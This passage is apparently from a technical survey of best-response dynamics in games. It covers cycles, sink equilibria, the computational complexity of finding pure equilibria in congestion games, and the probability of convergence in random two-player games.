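If they start at (Film, Opera) and one of them moves, they end up together, which is an equilibrium. If both always move at once, they switch between (Film, Opera) and (Opera, Film) forever. The game has an exact potential, but a potential is only sure to rise when one player moves at a time. *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) has a larger example, in which five players propose frequencies to one another. One-at-a-time best responses always converge there, but simultaneous ones can cycle.

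With two players, simultaneous play consists of two separate chains of replies. One starts with the row player's initial strategy. The column player replies to it in the first round, the row player replies to that reply in the second, and so on. The other starts with the column player's initial strategy. Each chain is alternating best-response play, so in a potential game without ties each ends at an equilibrium. If both end at the same equilibrium, play stops. If they end at different ones, the players alternate forever between two profiles, each combining the row player's strategy from one equilibrium with the column player's strategy from the other.

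This explains why Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues find no loops longer than two steps in two-player random potential games. It also suggests why the two-step loop is so common there. A common-interest game with n strategies each and random payoffs has about n/2 pure equilibria on average, so the two chains seldom end at the same one. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that if the game is large enough, play falls into a two-step loop within 16 rounds with probability at least 99%. In their simulations with three or more players, by contrast, the share of runs that reached an equilibrium approached one as the number of strategies grew.

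Without a potential, the chains need not end at equilibria at all. In the 3-by-3 game, suppose both players move at once from (T,R). One chain goes round T, C, M and L, and the other alternates between R and B. The result is

(T,R) → (B,C) → (M,R) → (B,L) → (T,R).

These are the four cells where both players get 0. From each of them, one player could reach the equilibrium by moving alone. Simultaneous play reaches (B,R) only if it starts there.

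### Sink equilibria

When play doesn't settle on one profile, it may still settle on a set of them. *Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta, 2005) introduced the sink equilibrium, a set of profiles in which best responses lead from each profile to every other and never lead out of the set.

From every profile, some path of best responses leads to a sink. If the next mover is chosen at random, play enters a sink with probability one, by the same argument as for weakly acyclic games. It then visits every profile in that sink again and again. In *On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink Equilibria*, Mirrokni and Skopalik (2009) characterize the profiles in sinks as exactly those whose probability of being played does not vanish as a random sequence of best responses gets longer.

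Matching pennies has one sink, which contains all four profiles. Milchtaich's six-profile loop has exits, so it is not a sink, and the only sinks in his game are the two equilibria. A game is weakly acyclic exactly when every sink is a single profile.

This long-run description depends on players moving in random order. If they take turns in the fixed order 1, 2, 3, play can stay on Milchtaich's loop forever, even though the loop isn't a sink. The description also doesn't apply to simultaneous play, which doesn't follow the best-response graph.

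Goemans and colleagues also use sinks to measure how good the outcome is. Their measure, the price of sinking, is the best possible total payoff divided by the average total in the worst sink. In the loop of the 3-by-3 game, random play spends a quarter of its time at each profile, so each player averages 1.5 instead of the 3 they would get at (B,R), and the price of sinking is 6/3 = 2.

The ratio between the best outcome and the outcome of best-response play can differ greatly from the corresponding ratio for Nash equilibria. In one game, each of n players has a responsible strategy and several irresponsible ones. One of the irresponsible strategies always gives a player the highest payoff, but which one depends on what the others are doing. When opponents randomise, no single irresponsible strategy reliably gives a high payoff, so most players act responsibly in a Nash equilibrium and the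 outcome is close to the best possible. In best-response play, players respond to each other's current choices and can always pick the right irresponsible strategy, so play ends in outcomes n times worse than the best one.

### What a cycle proves

A recent example shows what finding a cycle does and does not prove. *The Price of Universal Temporal Reachability* (Bui-Xuan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which players build a network by buying links for particular time slots. A player's cost is a fixed price for each link and slot they buy, plus the sum of their distances to everyone else. A path counts only if each link on it has a later slot than the one before.

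Their cycle has nine players, three of whom take turns buying or dropping a direct link to a fourth player. At the start, two of the three have such a link. The first drops theirs because they can reach the fourth player through someone else's link. The second then buys one, the third drops theirs, and after six moves the network is back in its starting state.

This proves that the game has no potential function, since such a function would have to rise six times and end at its original value. The game still always has a pure equilibrium, for example when every pair of players has a direct link in slot 1. No path can then use two links, so a player who drops a link loses contact with somebody, and a player who adds one gains nothing.

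The cycle does not prove that the equilibria are unreachable, because the other six players never get a turn in it and a different order of play might lead out. Bui-Xuan and colleagues leave open whether some sequence of best responses reaches an equilibrium from every start. Milchtaich's game and the 3-by-3 game both have a cycle and an equilibrium, but best responses can reach an equilibrium from every start only in Milchtaich's game.

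### Loops in continuous time

These loops might arise because players switch entirely to a new strategy at each step. We can test this by letting players hold mixtures of strategies and change them gradually. In continuous-time best-response dynamics, each player's mixture shifts steadily towards their current best response. In the replicator dynamic, the weight on a strategy grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the player's average.

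Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, prove that a loop is stable under one of these dynamics exactly when it is stable under the other. They also show that a loop of more than four profiles is stable under both if no better response leaves it. Examples include Jordan's six-profile loop and the loop in a 3-by-3 game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964 to show that learning need not lead to equilibrium. Play in Shapley's game cycles forever but slows down. Under continuous fictitious play, a closely related dynamic, the time spent at each profile grows geometrically from lap to lap.

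Loops of four profiles are a special case because the players' best responses can keep going round the loop while their mixtures approach a mixed equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou show that this kind of play persists exactly when the game has a mixed Nash equilibrium supported on the four profiles. The 3-by-3 game has such an equilibrium, in which each player puts half their weight on each of their two strategies in the block and gets 1.5 on average, while the third strategy would give 0. Continuous play that starts near the block therefore never reaches (B,R).

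The same test applies to the game from the previous section, where best responses cycle through (T,L) → (M,L) → (M,C) → (T,C) → (T,L) but better responses can escape. At (T,C) the column player gets 1. Switching to L would give them 3 and continue the cycle, while switching to R would give them 2 and leave it. But in the block's mixed equilibrium, R has an expected payoff of only 2/3, compared with 5/3 for L or C, so continuous best-response play can cycle there indefinitely too.

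The result does not extend to every set of profiles that better responses cannot leave. *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) constructs a three-player game with such a set, and learning that starts close to the set drifts away from it. The paper studies a family of dynamics that includes the replicator. It proves that a set with no exit attracts nearby play if it is a complete block, meaning that each player keeps some of their strategies and the set contains every combination of them. The upper left block of the 3-by-3 game and the single profile (B,R) are both complete blocks with no exit, so in continuous time, too, the starting point determines which of them play ends in.

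## Worst-case proofs: how many steps and how much computation

In a finite game with a potential function, best-response play always stops, but it may take many steps. Worst-case proofs separately address whether a game has a pure equilibrium, how much computation it takes to find one, and how many best responses it takes to reach one. For example, every congestion game has a pure equilibrium, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in all of them.

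"Quickly" here means in polynomial time, meaning that the running time is at most some fixed power of the length of the game's description. Searching a written-out payoff table is quick, so the hard cases are games with a short description, such as congestion games or games with a small table for each player, where the number of profiles can be exponential in the length of the description.

### Does a pure equilibrium exist?

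Gottlob and colleagues prove that deciding whether a game with a short description has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the evidence is the equilibrium itself, which can be checked by testing at most n(m − 1) deviations. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, but nobody knows of such an algorithm.

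The proof translates logical formulas into games. A formula consists of clauses such as "X is true or Y is false", and the question is whether some choice of truth values satisfies every clause. Each variable and each clause becomes a player, and every player chooses T, F or a third strategy, U.

| Player | Gets 3 | Gets 2 | Gets 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clause | for T, if its variables all play T or F and satisfy it | for U, if its variables all play T or F and don't satisfy it; for F, if one of its variables plays U | otherwise |
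| Variable | for T or F, if all its clauses play T or F | for U, if one of its clauses plays U | otherwise |

If some truth values satisfy the formula, the variables can play them while the clauses play T. Every player then gets 3, the highest payoff in the game, so this is an equilibrium. If the variables' choices leave a clause unsatisfied, the clause switches to U. One of its variables then does better with U, after which the clause prefers F. Once none of its clauses plays U, the variable returns to T or F, possibly not the value it had before. Play can settle only if the variables choose values that satisfy the whole formula.

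The game has only three strategies per player, and nobody's payoff depends on more than three others. Small payoff tables alone therefore don't make it easy to decide whether a pure equilibrium exists, but the pattern of dependence can. Jiang and Safari (2010), in *Pure Nash Equilibria: Complete Characterization of Hard and Easy Graphical Games*, draw a graph of who affects whom and repeatedly remove players who affect nobody. Removing them doesn't change the answer, because they can choose best responses after everyone else's strategies are set. If there is a fixed limit on how many others affect each player, then under standard assumptions in complexity theory the question is easy for a class of graphs exactly when the graphs left after removal are close to trees, in the sense of having bounded treewidth.

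### How hard is it to compute one?

Every congestion game has a pure equilibrium, so the difficulty of finding one is measured with the class PLS (polynomial local search) rather than with NP-completeness. Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced PLS in 1988. A problem in PLS asks for a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. Polynomial time must be enough to produce a first solution, to compute the value of any solution, and either to find a better neighbour or to confirm that there is none. Each step therefore takes little computation, but there may be very many steps.

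Finding a pure equilibrium in a congestion game is a local search problem. Rosenthal's potential Φ assigns a value to each strategy profile, two profiles are neighbours if they differ by one player's deviation, and the pure equilibria are the local minima of Φ.

Local optimum problems can also become games. In Max-Cut, the task is to divide the nodes of a weighted graph into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the greatest total weight. Take this graph with four nodes:

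```
A --1-- B
|       |
2       2
|       |
D --1-- C
```

Each node of a weighted graph is a player who chooses Left or Right and earns the total weight of its edges to nodes on the other side. When a player switches sides, the weight of the cut changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The weight of the cut is therefore an exact potential, and a pure equilibrium is a cut whose weight no single node can increase by switching sides.

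This becomes a congestion game if each edge has two resources, one for Left and one for Right. A resource costs nothing when one player uses it, and costs each player the edge's weight when two do. A player who chooses Left uses the Left resources of all their edges, so their cost is the total weight of their edges to nodes on the same side. Φ is the total weight of the uncut edges.

| Play | Left | Right | Weight cut | Φ |
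| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | A, B, C, D | – | 0 | 6 |
| A moves | B, C, D | A | 3 | 3 |
| then B moves | C, D | A, B | 4 | 2 |
| or C moves instead of B | B, D | A, C | 6 | 0 |

The last two profiles are both equilibria, but only the second is the best cut. Finding the best cut is harder than finding an equilibrium, and it isn't necessary for solving the game.

With whole-number weights, each move lowers Φ by at least 1, so this game stops after at most six moves. But a thirty-digit weight fits on one line, and with a weight that large the same argument allows up to 10³⁰ moves. The difficulty comes from large numbers that take little space to write.

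Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, use a similar construction to prove that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete. Any problem in PLS can be translated into this one, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would find local optima for every problem in PLS. They reduce from a variant of Max-Cut in which each edge joins three nodes and counts as cut unless all three are on the same side.

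The result still holds when all players have the same strategy set. Fabrikant and colleagues start with a game in which the sets differ and add a private resource for each player, which has no delay with one user and a very large delay with two. They add each player's private resource to every strategy in that player's old set. All players may then choose from all the sets, but in equilibrium exactly one player uses a strategy from each set.

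If the strategies are routes through a network and all players travel between the same two points, a pure equilibrium can be found in polynomial time. Fabrikant and colleagues replace each link by n parallel copies with delays d(1), d(2), …, d(n) and room for one player each. Sending n players through the new network with the smallest total delay minimises Φ, and standard minimum-cost flow methods do this in polynomial time. In the earlier three-player example, link A becomes copies with delays 1, 2 and 3, and link B becomes copies with delays 2, 4 and 6. The three smallest delays are 1, 2 and 2, which puts two players on A and one on B, the equilibrium that best responses also reached. The method needs delays that never fall as more players join, because otherwise the flow could use a later copy with a lower delay without using the earlier ones.

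If players travel between different pairs of points, finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete again. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) gives a shorter proof that reduces directly from Max-Cut, and *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2020) notes that the problem remains PLS-complete even with linear delays.

### How many best responses does it take?

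Fabrikant and colleagues also show that some congestion games have profiles from which every improvement path to an equilibrium is exponentially long, whichever players move and whether they choose best responses or merely better ones. The PLS result leaves open the possibility of a fast algorithm, but the result about path lengths doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) explains that many reductions between local search problems are "tight", meaning that long paths in one problem carry over to the other.

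Finding an equilibrium that improving play can reach from a given profile is harder still. It is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. So even a fast method for finding some equilibrium might not help predict where play from a particular start can end.

Paths are short, however, when each player picks just one resource. With n players and r resources, there are at most nr different delay values. Suppose we rank these from lowest to highest and replace each delay in Φ by its rank. A player moves only to a resource with a lower delay, so each move reduces the sum of the ranks by at least 1. The sum has n terms of at most nr each, so play stops after at most n²r moves, or 1,000 for ten players and ten resources.

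*On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games* (Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking, 2006) extends the polynomial bound to all games in which each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid. For example, the strategies may be all choices of exactly three resources from a list, or all sets of links that connect every node of a network without a loop. When a player changes to a best response in such a game, each dropped resource can be paired with a new one that is no slower, and at least one of the new ones is faster, so the ranks still fall. In the Max-Cut game, by contrast, a player who changes sides swaps a whole bundle of resources at once, and a large saving on one can outweigh losses on several others. Ranks do not show whether the saving is larger than the losses.

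Skopalik and Vöcking (2007), in *Inapproximability of Congestion Games*, collect the results for games with n players and r resources:

| Strategies | Same for all players | Different between players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bases of a matroid | on the order of n²r² best responses at most | on the order of n²r² best responses at most |
| Routes in a network | polynomial time, by minimum-cost flow | PLS-complete |
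| Any sets of resources | PLS-complete | PLS-complete |

### The average potential game

In potential games with n players and m strategies each, best-response dynamics with a fixed rotation of players takes n·mⁿ⁻¹ turns in the worst case, including turns in which a player keeps the same strategy. For ten players with ten strategies each, that is ten billion turns. The average over random potential games is about 1.78n turns, or roughly 18 for ten players.

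Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues define a random potential game as one in which each profile's potential is drawn independently at random. Let q be the chance that the current profile has a higher potential than all m − 1 alternatives of the next player. If it doesn't, the player moves to the best alternative, and the new q is equally likely to be anywhere between the old q and 1. Each move therefore multiplies 1 − q by a random factor between 0 and 1, with a geometric mean of 1/e. After about ln n moves, 1 − q is down to about 1/n, and there is a good chance that no other player can improve.

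The calculation ignores the small chance that a player's alternatives include profiles that play has already examined, but this makes no difference in the limit of many players. The number of strategies does not affect the result either, because having more alternatives makes each best response better and correspondingly harder to beat. The exact average is ln n plus a constant of at most 1.78. Most of the 18 turns above therefore change nothing, and nine of them are needed just to confirm the equilibrium.

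Random potential games are easy partly because they have so many equilibria. A profile is an equilibrium if none of its n(m − 1) unilateral deviations has a higher potential. In the example, this happens with probability 1/91, so the game has about 110 million equilibria on average. A hard congestion game is very different from a typical draw from this distribution, because the same few costs determine the payoffs at all its profiles, and those costs can be chosen to make the path long.

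Smoothed analysis lies between worst-case and average-case analysis. It takes a worst-case game and adds a little random noise to its costs. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) shows that, under such noise, a profile close to equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time on average. This is better evidence about practical games than an average over uniformly random games, but the result is for approximate equilibria.

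### Does a weaker goal help?

An α-approximate equilibrium is a profile at which no player can cut their cost by more than a factor of α. Approximately minimising the potential can be done in polynomial time for every problem in PLS, but it does not guarantee such an equilibrium, because a player may still be able to cut their own cost by a large factor. For example, if the potential is 1,000, a player who cuts their cost from 2 to 1 lowers it by only 0.1%.

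In *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* (2008), Skopalik and Vöcking prove that finding an α-approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete for every polynomial-time computable α > 1. They build a congestion game in which some players act as logic gates, others hold the input, and a group of clock players counts down, triggering changes in the input that improve the solution. The clock can stop only when no improvement is left. The delays of a player's different strategies always differ by at least a factor of α, so every α-approximate equilibrium of the game is exact.

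The construction needs delay functions with huge jumps. *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2011) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds approximate equilibria within a constant factor under mild restrictions. The factor is just over 2 for linear delays and grows rapidly with the degree for polynomial delays.

Limiting how much one more user can raise a link's delay does not always make best-response play fast. Chien and Sinclair showed in 2007 that if the increase is at most a fixed factor, some sequence of improving moves in symmetric network games reaches an approximate equilibrium in polynomially many steps. Skopalik and Vöcking found asymmetric games under the same limit in which every sequence of sufficiently large improvements from some profile is exponentially long.

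Allowing mixed strategies doesn't make the problem easy either. *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that finding any equilibrium, mixed or pure, is complete for the class of problems in both PLS and PPAD, the class associated with Nash's existence theorem.

A much weaker goal still is that no player plays their worst response. With ten strategies, each player could then choose any of nine. Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Computational Intractability of Not Worst Responding* that this is as hard as finding a pure equilibrium. Deciding whether such a profile exists is NP-complete in general, and finding one in a potential game is PLS-complete.

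Their proof for general games uses groups of m players who choose numbers from 0 to m − 1. Player ℓ's payoff is the remainder when ℓ plus the sum of the group's numbers is divided by m. At any profile, the members of a group get the payoffs 0, 1, …, m − 1 in some order, so one gets 0 and would gain by choosing any other number. With m = 2, this is matching pennies. Everyone also gets a bonus if the groups' choices together encode a solution to a logical puzzle. Any solution is a pure equilibrium, and if the puzzle has none, somebody is always playing their worst response.

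This trick cannot work for potential games, because the groups' payoffs are cyclic. For potential games, Ahunbay and colleagues instead replace each player of a hard two-strategy game with a large group that collectively chooses the player's strategy. The group has 144 members when each member has three strategies. The rule for combining their choices ensures that at every profile, some member would flip the group's decision by switching to any other strategy. If the original player would gain by switching, that member is therefore playing a worst response.

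The result depends on the guarantee covering every player. In a large game where each player has ten strategies, about 90% of players avoid their worst response in a random profile, so it is easy to find a profile where 85% do by drawing profiles at random and checking them. Finding one where 95% do is NP-hard. If players must instead play a best response, the threshold between easy and hard is 10%. Ahunbay and colleagues stress that these are worst-case results, and they leave the average case open.

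### Search with and without memory

The results on long paths apply only to searches in which every move raises the mover's payoff. A tabu search may also make moves that lower it, which could let it reach an equilibrium in fewer steps. PLS-completeness, however, applies to every algorithm, whatever it remembers and however it chooses its moves. If a tabu search found a pure equilibrium in polynomial time in every congestion game, every problem in PLS could be solved in polynomial time. For general games, the NP-completeness result implies that a search that stops after polynomially many steps cannot in general distinguish a game without an equilibrium from one whose equilibrium it missed, unless P = NP.

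In a potential game, players who move only to improve their payoffs never return to an earlier profile, so storing past profiles to avoid revisiting them has no effect. Suppose a search can query one player's payoffs at a time, against the others' current strategies, and store every answer. On random potential games, best-response play with the same order of players is provably at least as likely as any such search to have finished after a given number of queries. The proof relies on the potential, so it does not cover random games without one.

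## Two-player random games: the chance of reaching an equilibrium or a cycle

Best-response play always stops in a potential game, but a large game with random payoffs almost never has a potential. To find out how often play stops without one, mathematicians compute the probability for games whose payoffs are all drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The choice of distribution doesn't matter, because best responses depend only on the order of the payoffs. If both players have m strategies, each of a player's strategies has probability 1/m of being the best response to a given strategy of the opponent.

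There are therefore m²ᵐ possible patterns of best responses, all equally likely, so the probability of an outcome is the share of patterns that produce it. When each player has two strategies, there are 16 patterns. Twelve have one pure equilibrium, two have two equilibria, and two have none, as in matching pennies.

Results on random games show how best-response dynamics behave when the game has no structure that helps or hinders them. They do not predict how often the dynamics reach an equilibrium in games that arise in practice, such as congestion games.

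### How often a pure equilibrium exists

A profile is a pure equilibrium if the row player's payoff is the highest in its column and the column player's payoff is the highest in its row. The two conditions are independent, and each holds with probability 1/m. A random game has m² profiles, so the expected number of pure equilibria is exactly 1 for every m.

Imelda Powers showed in 1990 that the number of pure equilibria in large random games follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the usual distribution for a count of many rare and nearly independent events. About 37% of large games have no pure equilibrium, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have more. So about 63% have at least one, compared with 87.5% of games in which each player has two strategies.

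### The chance of reaching one

Suppose the column player starts with a random strategy and the row player moves first. The row player's reply is equally likely to be any of the m rows, and the column player's reply to that row is equally likely to be any of the m columns. The same holds for later replies, as long as each player is answering a strategy that has not come up before.

Eventually a player's best response is a strategy they have already used, and from then on play repeats itself. If it is their current strategy, neither player wants to switch and play has reached an equilibrium; otherwise, play has entered a cycle.

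When reply number i is due, the mover has already used i/2 strategies, rounded down and counting the column player's starting strategy. The probability that the first t replies are all new is therefore

η(t) = the product, over i from 1 to t, of 1 − ⌊i/2⌋/m.

If they are all new, exactly one of the m possible next replies gives an equilibrium. The chance of reaching one is then

(η(1) + η(2) + … + η(2m − 1)) / m.

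When each player has two strategies, the chance of reaching an equilibrium is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/2 = 7/8. This equals the share of such games that have an equilibrium, because a cycle uses all four strategies, so a game with a cycle has no equilibrium.

For large m, the calculation resembles the birthday problem of finding the chance that two people in a group share a birthday. The probability that t replies are all new is about e^(−t²/4m), and summing over t gives about √(πm). Dividing by m gives the chance of reaching an equilibrium, about √(π/m).

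| Strategies each | Games with a pure equilibrium | Chance of reaching one | √(π/m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 87.5% | 87.5% | – |
| 10 | 67% | 48% | 56% |
| 100 | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.5% | 5.6% |

Heinrich and colleagues derive the same sum and limit. They simulated 10,000 random games of each size, and the share of runs that reached an equilibrium matched the formula up to sampling noise. Drawing the next mover at random gives the same probability as strict alternation but takes about twice as long, because on average half the draws pick the player who has just moved.

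Play settles into its final pattern quickly. When each player has 100 strategies, a strategy recurs after about 18 replies on average, although the game has 10,000 profiles. The chance that play ends in a loop with k strategies of each player is the same sum without its first 2k − 2 terms. For 100 strategies, the chance is 17% for an equilibrium, 15% for a loop of four strategies and 13% for a loop of six. An equilibrium is the most likely single outcome, but only slightly, and play usually ends in a loop because many loop lengths are possible.

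A stricter requirement is that best responses reach an equilibrium from every starting profile. Wiese and Heinrich (2021), in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, call such games convergent and show that the share of convergent games with any given number of pure equilibria goes to zero as the number of players or strategies grows. For two players, the calculation above also limits the total share of convergent games. A random start always succeeds in a convergent game, so at most 17% of games with 100 strategies per player are convergent.

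### Counting the loops

Karelas and colleagues count the loops in the whole game instead of following play from one start. A loop contains ℓ strategies of each player, and an equilibrium is a loop with ℓ = 1. In a large game there are about m²ˡ/ℓ ways to choose a loop for a given ℓ. Each loop has 2ℓ arrows, and each arrow is present with probability 1/m. The average number of loops is therefore about 1/ℓ, which gives one equilibrium, half a loop of four strategies and a third of a loop of six. As m grows, the number of loops for each fixed ℓ approaches a Poisson distribution, so about 39% of large games have at least one loop of four strategies.

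The rule 1/ℓ fails once ℓ is comparable to √m, because a long loop has to avoid using the same strategy twice. The longest loop has length of order √m. Summing 1/ℓ up to that length gives the average total number of loops, which grows like (1/2) ln m. Going from 100 strategies to 10,000 adds only about 2.3 loops on average.

Play rarely finds an equilibrium, even though a game has one on average and only a handful of loops, because longer loops are reached from more starting points. Play from a random start is about equally likely to end in a loop of any given short length, but a game has on average only 1/ℓ loops with ℓ strategies of each player. Each of these loops must therefore be reached from about ℓ times as many starts as an equilibrium is. This happens because a chain of replies can enter a loop at any of its strategies, and longer loops have more of them.

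### Symmetric, zero-sum and common-interest games

Karelas and colleagues repeat the count for games in which one player's payoffs determine the other's. In a symmetric game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose from the same strategies, and swapping their choices swaps their payoffs. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a common-interest game, both always get the same payoff.

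| Type of game | Average number of pure equilibria | With 10 strategies each | Average number of loops, equilibria included | Longest loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent payoffs | 1 | 1 | about (1/2) ln m | order √m |
| Symmetric | 2 − 1/m | 1.9 | about (3/4) ln m | order √m |
| Zero-sum | (m!)²/(2m − 1)! | 0.0001 | about (1/2) ln m | order √m |
| Common-interest | m²/(2m − 1) | 5.3 | same as the number of equilibria | equilibria only |

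In a symmetric game, a profile where both players choose the same strategy is an equilibrium if that strategy is a best response to itself for the row player, because it is then also one for the column player. Each of the m such profiles is an equilibrium with probability 1/m, so together they contribute one equilibrium on average. The other profiles contribute almost one more on average, and their equilibria come in mirror-image pairs. As m grows, the share of symmetric games with a pure equilibrium approaches about 78%, compared with 63% for games with independent payoffs.

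Some longer loops can also be their own mirror image, so if half of their arrows are present, the other half must be too. This is possible only if ℓ is odd, and it adds another 1/ℓ loops on average for each odd ℓ, which accounts for the increase from (1/2) ln m to (3/4) ln m.

Large random zero-sum games almost never have a pure equilibrium. If each player has m strategies, the row player's payoff at an equilibrium must be higher than the m − 1 others in its column and, because the column player wants it to be low, lower than the m − 1 others in its row. With ten strategies each, about one game in 9,000 has a pure equilibrium.

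In a longer loop, the column maxima and row minima are in different cells, so no payoff has to be both. These maxima and minima are nearly independent in large games. The number of longer loops is therefore almost the same as with independent payoffs, and best-response play in a large random zero-sum game nearly always ends up going round one of them.

In a common-interest game, a profile is an equilibrium if its payoff is the highest of the 2m − 1 payoffs in its row and column. This has probability 1/(2m − 1), which is much more than 1/m². Best-response dynamics cannot cycle, because every move raises the shared payoff.

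### Better responses escape where best responses don't

Amiet and colleagues compare best responses with a rule that accepts any improvement. At each step, a randomly drawn player switches to a random strategy among those that give a higher payoff than the current one. With independent payoffs, this rule reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, up to an error of order 1/m. Only about 63% of large games have a pure equilibrium, so the rule finds one in almost every large game that has one, while best responses almost never do.

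The difference arises because traps, which are sink equilibria with more than one profile, form more easily under best responses. A best-response trap only has to contain the highest payoff in each of its rows and columns, while a better-response trap has to contain every improving move from each of its profiles.

Consider a trap of four profiles, formed by two rows and two columns. For better responses, the column player's two highest payoffs in each of the two rows must lie inside the block, and so must the row player's two highest payoffs in each of the two columns. In addition, the moves inside the block must form a cycle, which has probability 1/8. We can then compare the average number of traps:

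| Strategies each | Four-profile loops of best responses | Four-profile traps for better responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.22 | 1/72 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 1 in 196 million |

The 3-by-3 game from the earlier sections, where even better responses can't leave the upper left block, is therefore unusual. Only one in 72 random 3-by-3 games has such a block, and with more strategies these blocks almost never occur.

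Larger traps require a different argument. Suppose the game has an equilibrium in row r and column c. No profile in row r can belong to a trap, because the column player could move directly from there to the equilibrium. The same is true of column c, with the row player moving.

If a trap has many profiles in some other row, then at each of them the row player could leave the trap by switching to row r, unless row r gives a lower payoff there. Each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so with 20 profiles in one row, the chance that the row player never wants to leave is about one in a million. If the trap instead has only a few profiles in each of many rows and columns, all of these rows and columns must have their highest payoffs inside the trap, which is also extremely unlikely.

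The theorem puts no limit on the number of steps, and a player who picks improvements at random may move many times before reaching the equilibrium. It also assumes that the player chooses among all better responses, since a rule that always picked the same one could get stuck in a loop again.

### Payoffs that partly coincide

Independent payoffs and common interests are two extremes, and best responses fail in large games at one and always succeed at the other. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Two-Person Random Games with Correlated Payoffs*, study the games in between. They start from independent payoffs and toss a biased coin for each profile. With probability p, they replace the column player's payoff with the row player's, and otherwise they leave it alone. The average number of pure equilibria is then

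p·m²/(2m − 1) + (1 − p),

or about pm/2 for large m. With 100 strategies each and p = 0.1, that is about six equilibria instead of one.

For any fixed p above zero, the probability that best responses reach an equilibrium goes to one as m grows, so even a slight overlap of interests is enough in a sufficiently large game. The result still holds if p shrinks as m grows, as long as p shrinks more slowly than any negative power of m.

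A rough count shows why play is more likely to reach an equilibrium when the players' payoffs sometimes coincide. With probability p, a reply leads to a profile where both players get the same payoff. That payoff is the highest of the mover's m options, and the other player compares it with m − 1 new ones, so it is also their highest with a probability of about 1/2. A reply therefore leads to an equilibrium with probability about p/2, instead of 1/m when payoffs never coincide. Play needs around 2/p replies to reach an equilibrium, while a cycle takes on the order of √m replies to form. By this count, with 100 strategies each and p = 0.1, the chance of reaching an equilibrium rises from 17% to roughly 60%.

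The proof by Mimun and colleagues uses runs of consecutive profiles at which the two players' payoffs are equal. The shared payoff keeps rising during a run, and the longer the run, the less likely the next player can improve on it. In a large enough game, play reaches a long run before it completes a cycle.

If p = 1, the players have a common interest, and the average number of steps tends to e − 1, or about 1.7, as the number of strategies m grows. After the first reply, the other player can improve with a probability of about 1/2. If they do, the new payoff is the highest of about 2m payoffs, and the next player can beat it with a probability of about 1/3, then 1/4, and so on.

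Yosef Rinott and Marco Scarsini showed in 2000 that as the game grows, the number of pure equilibria goes to zero if the two players' payoffs at each profile are negatively correlated, and to infinity if they are positively correlated. The 63% chance that a pure equilibrium exists applies only to the borderline case of independent payoffs.

### Which equilibrium play reaches

When a game has many equilibria, the one that play reaches can depend on the starting profile. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting profiles from which best responses lead to it. Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues (2024), in *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games*, pick a game at random from all two-player ordinal potential games in which both players have the same number of strategies. They study the joint distribution of the basin sizes and find the exact limit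 of each basin's expected size.

Best responses in these games work as in a common-interest game whose shared payoff is the potential. With about m/2 equilibria, the average basin contains about 2/m of the starting profiles, or 2% when each player has 100 strategies. Basins differ in size, because an equilibrium with a low potential has only lower values in the rest of its row and column, and these are rarely best replies to other strategies. An equilibrium with a high potential can have many high values in its row and column, and play that reaches one of these from another row or column can then move to the equilibrium. Best responses therefore favor good equilibria more than a uniform random choice among the equilibria does.

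### Loops and other learning rules

Few people would follow best responses mechanically for long. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, tested by simulation whether the loops of best-response play also matter for players who adjust in other ways. They generated random two-player games with payoffs ranging from zero-sum to common-interest and ran five learning rules on them:

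- reinforcement learning, in which players repeat what has paid well;
- fictitious play, in which they respond to the opponent's past frequencies;
- replicator dynamics;
- experience-weighted attraction, which combines reinforcement with beliefs about the opponent;
- level-k learning, in which players try to think some steps ahead of the opponent.

For each game, they counted the strategies involved in best-response loops and in equilibria, and calculated the loops' share of the total. In the 3-by-3 game, the loop involves four strategies and the equilibrium two, so the share is two thirds. This share approximately predicted how often the learning rules failed to settle, with an R² above 0.75, meaning it accounted for more than three quarters of the variation. When the rules did not settle, their behaviour was often chaotic.

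This is good evidence that loops also matter for players who don't always jump to the best reply. The learning rules use gradual adjustment, memory or reasoning about the opponent, all of which the best-response graph leaves out. The match is not exact, though, and some rules settle despite a loop. In matching pennies, best responses cycle forever, while in fictitious play the players' average frequencies approach the mixed equilibrium of half heads and half tails.

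The results also fit the theory. Loops are common when payoffs are independent or opposed and rare when they are aligned, and Pangallo and colleagues use this to explain why learning fails in complicated, competitive games.

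## Random games with many players: order of play and reachability

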